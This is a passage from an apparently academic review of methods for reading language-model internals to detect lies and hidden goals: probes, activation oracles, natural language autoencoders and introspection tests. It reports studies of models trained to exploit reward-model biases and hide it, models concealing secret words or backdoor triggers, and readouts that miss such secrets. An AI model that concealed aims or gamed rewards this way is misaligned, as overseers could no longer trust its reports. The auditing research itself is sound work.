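Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly, had a larger effect. It raised the scores of false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. Across all the topics tested, the misaligned model defended 56% of the claims and reasoned from 82% of them. Its truth direction also changed, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 to the original, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for it. The original model's probe still showed an equal or larger rise in the scores.

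These results suggest that playing a role needn't reverse a truth probe, which seems to conflict with the Gemma results. But Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements, while the Gemma probe was trained on the model's yes/no replies, which are more closely tied to what the model is supposed to say. The Gemma conversations also include many turns in which the model has already taken a position. Running both probes on the same conversations would show which difference matters.

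### A probe frozen at the first turn

An ordinary follow-up question can change a probe's score. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was right, then applied it unchanged to later answers. When the user simply asked for the answer again, the model corrected none of its errors in 200 questions, but the probe's average score for the 81 answers that stayed wrong rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 67 cases where the model repeated its wrong answer exactly, the average rise was 0.40.

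Across all 200 questions, the probe's scores rose by an average of 0.15. The 81 wrong answers account for this rise (81 × 0.38 / 200 ≈ 0.15), so the scores of the other answers can't have changed much on average. The probe became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, rather than just scoring every answer higher.

These scores are for questions the probe had trained on. On new questions, the rise was still 0.32, and none of the control probes trained on shuffled labels matched it. The rise was smaller in Llama 3 8B, at 0.20. The effect did not generalize to new questions in the other four models, and in Mistral 7B and Phi-4 the scores of wrong answers fell.

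Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probe doesn't track truth alone. The score rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it, and fell when a wrong suggestion made the model abandon a right answer, as it would if the probe tracked truth. A probe that responds partly to truth and partly to repetition would fit all the results. The finding is also exploratory, because neither of Tran's preregistered hypotheses was confirmed.

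### Directions for personas and for knowledge

If a probe can confuse what a model knows with the role it is playing, using a separate direction for each might detect lies better. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built both directions without using labelled lies. They tested the directions on datasets from *Liars' Bench* and, for Llama, also on a set of instructed lies.

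To compute the persona direction, the researchers had a model answer the same 30 questions in 25 roles. Twelve roles were deceptive, such as a spin doctor and a witness who pretends to have forgotten. The other 13 were honest, such as a whistleblower and a novice who admits not knowing. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of the honest roles from that of the deceptive ones.

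The knowledge direction is the difference in average activations between two groups of 60 questions. The model could answer the questions in the first group, but nobody could answer those in the second, which asked about unrecorded details of real places. The same denials, such as "I do not know the answer," follow every question, so they are false in the first group and true in the second.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the persona direction separated lies from honest replies with an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Much of that lead may come from the variety of the roles, because a probe trained on all the other datasets together did almost as well as the persona direction once the researchers left out one dataset (0.915 against 0.917).

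In that dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it had answered elsewhere. Nearly every lie is a denial and most honest replies claim knowledge, so just checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues removed this clue by comparing lies and honest denials with the same wording. The last row of the table gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

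| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona direction's lead over ordinary probes across datasets | +0.184 | −0.106 | +0.094 | +0.175 |
| Same wording: best persona direction | 0.721 | 0.550 | 0.784 | 0.624 |
| Same wording: knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.585 |
| Same wording: limit for random directions | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |

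When the wording was held fixed, a persona direction clearly outperformed the random directions only on Mistral. On this kind of lie, persona directions seem mainly to detect how deceptive characters phrase their replies. A persona direction built only from the roles about knowledge flagged 88% of Llama's lies but also 95% of its honest denials.

The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. The result for Gemma is less certain because the comparison includes only 34 lies. The good results don't prove that the direction measures what a model knows, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the direction could be detecting a difference between the questions. It also reversed in other settings. On a separate collection of Gemma's lies, its AUROC was 0.236, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Adding the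 two directions brought Llama's average to 0.922, hardly better than the persona direction alone.

### Different kinds of deception and different model sizes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues against expecting one direction to cover every kind of deception. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, using simple factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of statements.

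Across ten test datasets, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The 0.797 is too high because the researchers chose each probe using the same data they tested it on. But when they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching a probe to the type of deception therefore helps.

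On one set of questions from the MASK honesty test, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, while a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. In one example, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie, which resembles the expected-answer explanation for Gemma's reversals.

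*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the conclusion that such probes detect an intention to deceive. When Gemma 3 models were instructed to lie, between 29% and 41% of their answers were still correct, and in the two sizes tested, the probe detected these about as well as the false ones. It could have been detecting an intention that the model failed to carry out, or just the effect of the instruction.

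Kumar tested probes on three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, deceptive characters in roleplay, and MASK. The table shows averages of the reported AUROCs. For the last column, Kumar told the models to write in styles such as a pirate's or a robot's.

| Gemma 3 model | Factual questions, same kind as training | Other kinds of deception | Factual questions in eight new styles |
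|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.532 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.545 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.575 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.418 | 0.485 |

Near-perfect results on familiar data did not predict performance on other data. In the largest model, a probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Kumar writes that the types of deception become more separate as models grow, but the averages rise slightly up to 12B and then fall at 27B.

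The poor results with new styles depend heavily on the layer. After Kumar retrained the 27B model's probe on four of the styles, its AUROC on the other four averaged 0.983. But in the same experiment, a probe without the extra training already reached 0.921 on those four styles, compared with 0.485 in the original test. The original test used layer 27 and the new one used layer 34, so the change of layer probably accounts for most of the improvement. Training on the extra styles added only 0.06. Larger models may not be harder to read, but a layer that works perfectly on clean data can still be a poor choice for other text.

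Training a model against a readout can also make the readout unreliable, because the training may change the activations the readout uses without removing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

### Self-report under the same changes

Self-report is also sensitive to context. Ghosh and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence depends heavily on how researchers ask for it, and a persona prompt can change what a model says about nearly anything. If readouts and self-reports failed in different situations, researchers could use each to check the other.

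In the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question on the topic wrongly and the probe ranked the wrong answers above the right ones, so comparing the two would have revealed no conflict. With Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned personas, the statements changed a lot, but the probe's readings changed little and remained a reasonable guide to the facts.

Elsewhere the probe did worse than the model's answers. After Gemma criticised its own replies about chakras, it still answered 94.8% of the general questions correctly, but the probe's margin on those questions shrank. Tran's experiment compares the two more directly. The table shows the results when the user told Qwen2.5-7B that its answer was wrong and suggested another that was wrong or less accurate.

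| Measure | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the suggestion | ECE, first answer | ECE, after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

The probe lost much of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while P(True) kept all of it. Stated confidence got better at ranking answers but stayed about 0.3 below the model's actual accuracy. These results come from one model on one dataset, so they don't show that P(True) is generally more stable.

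Results from the lie-detection competition Aletheia's Quest also favoured self-report. Among the entries allowed to use activations, the winner scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Al Zami and colleagues' combined detector averaged 0.657 on the eight datasets they could test, which would have placed it 16th of 30. An ordinary probe at the same layer averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth.

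A self-report that changes may still be accurate. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a test where a model selects one of several numbered targets without naming it. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the copy which target it selected, so that the question can't affect the original. They then count how often the answer changes. If the model never settled on a target, a changing answer may describe its state better than a consistent one. Researchers could look for evidence of a stable choice by reading a probe on the same copies and checking whether the probe or the answer better predicts the model's later replies.

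## Readouts in sentences and the model's own introspection

A probe gives one number for one property, and researchers have to choose that property before they train the probe. They can't use it to discover a hidden goal unless they already suspect that goal. Two newer methods turn activations into sentences. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, and a natural language autoencoder describes them without being given a question. In both methods, a second language model writes the sentences, so its description of the first model is also a verbal report and can be wrong or invented.

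### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations they wanted to read. An oracle's prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the three question marks before the question holds the place of one activation vector. At each of these tokens, the method adds the vector v to the oracle's own early activation h:

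h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can read vectors from any layer. It then answers in ordinary text.

The training data was about a million questions with known answers. Some asked about the instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant had to use. Others were yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activations came from, a task that needs no labels. The questions about truth have the same labelling problem as truth probes.

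Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, it matched or beat the best method without access to activations, which had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is...".

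The oracle names the right word only 21% of the time, and its answers give little sign of which ones to trust. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also points out that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer correctly from that text alone. An auditor who already has the transcript would then learn nothing new. To rule out such answers, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and took activations from prompts that contained only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for open models correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of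 the time.

These oracles must have read information that wasn't in the text. But the fine-tuned open models answered the same sort of open question correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. The activations at a name may contain only part of what a model can recall when asked a question.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It uses two more copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which sees only those paragraphs, tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the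 average squared error as small as possible:

error = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's description and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild h from the description.

Anthropic's autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor returned the average activation for every description.

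This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some autoencoders drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. They had told Claude to focus the summaries on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text, so the verbaliser's descriptions sounded like reports of a model's thoughts before it had received any reward for accuracy.

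The best evidence for the descriptions comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Opus along the difference between the two vectors. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". In another test, Opus could see in the prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering in the same way produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector.

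Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a weaker interpretation of the reward experiment. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that the altered activation affects the choice, but not whether the original activation was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, since steering could change the answer in any of these cases. They raise the same objection to using autoencoders to detect evaluation awareness, where the descriptions might reflect how artificial a prompt looks.

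### A secret in the second model's weights

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the autoencoder in an audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. It might add chocolate to a recipe because one document claimed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Another language model acted as the auditor and had to find the cause of such habits.

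Auditors with the autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any of the model's training data, which auditors using earlier tools could not reliably do. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found, but it helped them connect a habit to the idea of reward-model bias. It did not help when auditors could search the collection that contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately.

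It is less clear that the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights also contained what the invented documents had taught. Given an activation that represented only chocolate in a recipe, it could have supplied the link to reward models itself. This hardly matters to an auditor, who learns the secret either way, but it does matter if the sentence is supposed to describe what one activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could in principle infer more than the activation contains. A linear probe has much less capacity to do so.

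Oracles have the same problem, and they can base an invented answer on the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's reply to a request for help with electronic locks, the oracle told an unrelated story about a brand name chosen to be memorable. Simply rewording questions also changed the oracles' scores by around ten percentage points.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

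Suppose the verbaliser writes that a text mentions King Jungjong whenever the text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that this name stands for "a text about the Joseon dynasty" and rebuild the activation accurately. The description then gets a high reward even if the text never mentions Jungjong. Šekrst and Geld point out that reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation truthfully.

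Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. They checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading, and a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other methods. The accuracy checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can check a claim about the model's intentions against a transcript in the same way.

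A claim that doesn't match the activation shouldn't help the reconstructor rebuild it. On average, deleting true claims did increase the error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use to tell whether an individual claim was false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reconstructor can distinguish an autoencoder's description of an activation from other descriptions. Across 40 conversations, the reconstructor preferred the correct description to descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it preferred the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, so the reconstructor may do no better than chance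 on this test.

Denamganaï assumed that the unedited description was true. Since these descriptions often contain false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the score towards 50%. The test also involved only one autoencoder. Even so, it shows that a perfect score at matching descriptions to activations is little evidence that the details are accurate. A private code between the two copies doesn't seem to be the cause, because the reconstruction barely changed when an unrelated model paraphrased the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that translating descriptions into French or shuffling their paragraphs did little harm.

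Better reconstruction can even make the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All scores rose sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem and when the author of a book had lived. The reward depends on how much of the activation a description helps to rebuild, so the verbaliser gets little reward for mentioning something that matters to an auditor but accounts for a tiny share of the variance.

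Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbaliser for true claims and penalising it for false ones, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, mostly by becoming vague. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

### An oracle that learns to ignore the secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a suspicious model's activations can make it harder to find out what the model is hiding. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy. The table shows how often different oracles named the hidden word in models that were trained only on the guessing game and gave clues to help the user. The last column also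 counts close associations.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or close association |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle with the most exposure to a secret word during training was the worst at reporting it. A plausible reason is that the word left a trace in every activation the oracle trained on, but the trace never helped answer a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Probes could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, and the failure seems to arise in the middle and later layers, where the oracle forms its answer. An oracle's activations can therefore contain information that its answers leave out.

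Oracles trained on models with different secrets also did worse than the original, so part of the decline isn't specific to a particular word. In models that had learned to refuse any question about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. The 94% is also much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for secret words. They trained their models mostly on ordinary chat so that the secret wouldn't leave an unnaturally obvious trace. Some of Bersia and Gaintseva's activations also came from replies that contained clues, so an oracle could have recovered a clue and guessed the word from it.

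An auditor could avoid this blind spot by training the reader on the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on the original model can be used on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss of explained variance. But the autoencoder could still miss a secret with little loss of explained variance, because one word may account for very little of the variance. A reader derived from a suspect model doesn't always develop such a blind spot. The verbaliser in Anthropic's audit started from the audited model, and its output still mentioned the secret.

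### Information that doesn't reach the sentence

If a description doesn't mention a hidden goal, the goal may be absent, or the oracle or verbaliser that produced the description may have failed to put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models represent some things in a form they can't express. In their example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The oracle and the verbaliser are both built from copies of the model, so they could have the same limitation.

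A reader can also miss information by reading the wrong layer. In Anthropic's audit, an autoencoder trained at a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those trained two-thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing's standard autoencoder, trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, was better at revealing some secret words when they gave it activations from an earlier layer. Reading 28 layers at once also made the verbaliser better at finding these words. So at least some of what a reader leaves out can be put into words but is missing from the layer it reads.

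Other omissions may occur because the information isn't in the activations, which may record what a model is computing now but not what it would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside one option, and asked a judge to tell from the descriptions whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any change to the method made the judge clearly better at this. They also cite later experiments by Karvonen and others, in which autoencoders and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

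These explanations are hard to tell apart because each would produce a readout that omits the information. When a probe succeeds where the sentences fail, at least some of the information must be present, as with the hidden words in Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles. Sentences can also do better than a probe, as an activation oracle did on Hollinsworth and colleagues' maths organism. Readouts in sentences can therefore suggest hypotheses that nobody thought to train a probe for, but their failure to mention something is poor evidence that the model isn't hiding it.

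### What simple questions recover

A readout from activations is most useful if it reveals something that ordinary questions don't. In one test, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog writer's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better reading the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than reading the text itself. That supports the view that models represent things they don't express. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would learn more by having it read the text.

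Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, without having to train secrets into a model. They used two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. To measure this, they wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts using GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model.

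The simplest way to detect the false answers was to show them to the same censored model as if another model had written them, and ask whether they were accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini. A linear probe trained on unrelated statements did about as well as the censored model's own judgement on the smaller Qwen model but worse on the larger one. The probe's main advantage was that it needed less compute, because the model didn't have to write a long assessment. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few learned features, mostly found features that merely reflected words already in the text.

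How the researchers asked made a large difference. When they asked the smaller model whether it had made inaccurate or biased statements, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. But it judged the same answers well when they appeared to come from someone else. This fits the view that a model can report the information if the question doesn't trigger the behaviour that suppresses it.

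Other simple changes got the models to reveal more facts. Placing 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt worked well, as did presenting the question as part of a document in which an "unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. Fine-tuning the smaller model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. The examples can't have taught it those facts, so it must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

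Censorship may be an unusually easy case, because the models sometimes tell the truth without any special method and outsiders know what the truth is. A model's aims are harder to check, and asking it to judge a statement as if another model had made it won't help if the statement is about its own aims. The judgement also needn't draw on the model's own activations, since GPT-4.1 mini could assess the same answers about as well without access to them.

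### Whether a model can read itself

If a model could inspect its own activations and report on them, researchers would have less need for separate tools to read them. To establish that a model can do this, researchers have to show that it has privileged access, meaning that it can report something about itself that an outsider couldn't work out from the same text.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds and asked on each trial whether they noticed one. He added a steering vector for a concept to the model's activations on some trials and changed nothing on others. A report counted as correct if the model recognised that something had been injected and named the concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that Claude sometimes detected the injections but doubt that this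 was introspection, because Claude may only have noticed that something was odd.

To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered the prompt instead of the activations. Suppose a model reports an injection in 40% of trials with altered activations, 40% with altered prompts and 0% with no alteration. This model can't tell a change to its internal state from a strange input, but without the altered-prompt trials, it would seem to detect injections, though unreliably. In the actual trials, three open models couldn't reliably distinguish the two. The result weakens Lindsey's interpretation, but it doesn't show that the Claude model he used would fail too, because Singh and colleagues couldn't test it.

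A model could also name the right concept without having inspected anything, because adding a vector for "dogs" makes it more likely to write about dogs whatever the question. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models can detect an injection but can't reliably identify the concept, and fall back on common words such as "apple".

In another kind of experiment, researchers leave the activations unaltered. They group sentences by how far the model's activations lie along a chosen direction, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. Since the labels come from the model's own activations, earlier studies took success as evidence that it could monitor them. But Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that used only the input, represented by word vectors from before the model had processed the sentence,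 and these did as well as the model. When the researchers changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, the model's performance fell to near chance.

Singh and colleagues express privileged access in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For a text t, the activations h(t) and a label y, they require that

I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high

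Taken literally, this can't happen in an experiment that doesn't change the activations. The model computes h from t, so h can't contain information about y that isn't already in t, and an outsider with a copy of the model could always recompute h. The useful question is therefore how much computation the outsider would need. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter definition by Siyuan Song and others, under which a model has privileged access only if it is more reliable than any outside method that requires no more computation. The input-only classifiers are a good test of this definition because they require much less computation than running the whole model.

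Injecting a vector meets the formal condition, because the change isn't in the text, so a model that detects it must be using its activations. Singh and colleagues reply that a model uses its activations for everything it does, including deciding whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They reserve the word for a separate process that monitors other computations and can fail independently of them. For example, a model might answer a question correctly but misjudge how confident it should be. They think behaviour alone can't establish that such a process exists, so researchers would need to find it inside the network.

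That is a demanding standard, and an auditor may not need it. A model that accurately reported its aims would be useful even if the report came from ordinary processing. A more serious problem for auditing is that the open models confused altered activations with altered prompts, which means their reports can be wrong about what they are supposed to describe.

Uzay Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B and found a set of components that detect anomalies. Adding a single learned vector increased correct reports of injections by about 75% on new concepts while leaving most of the model's computation unchanged. The model had evidently detected more injections than it reported, a cut-off problem like that of Villuri and colleagues' smallest model. The experiment doesn't show whether those components monitor the model's own state or respond to anything unusual.
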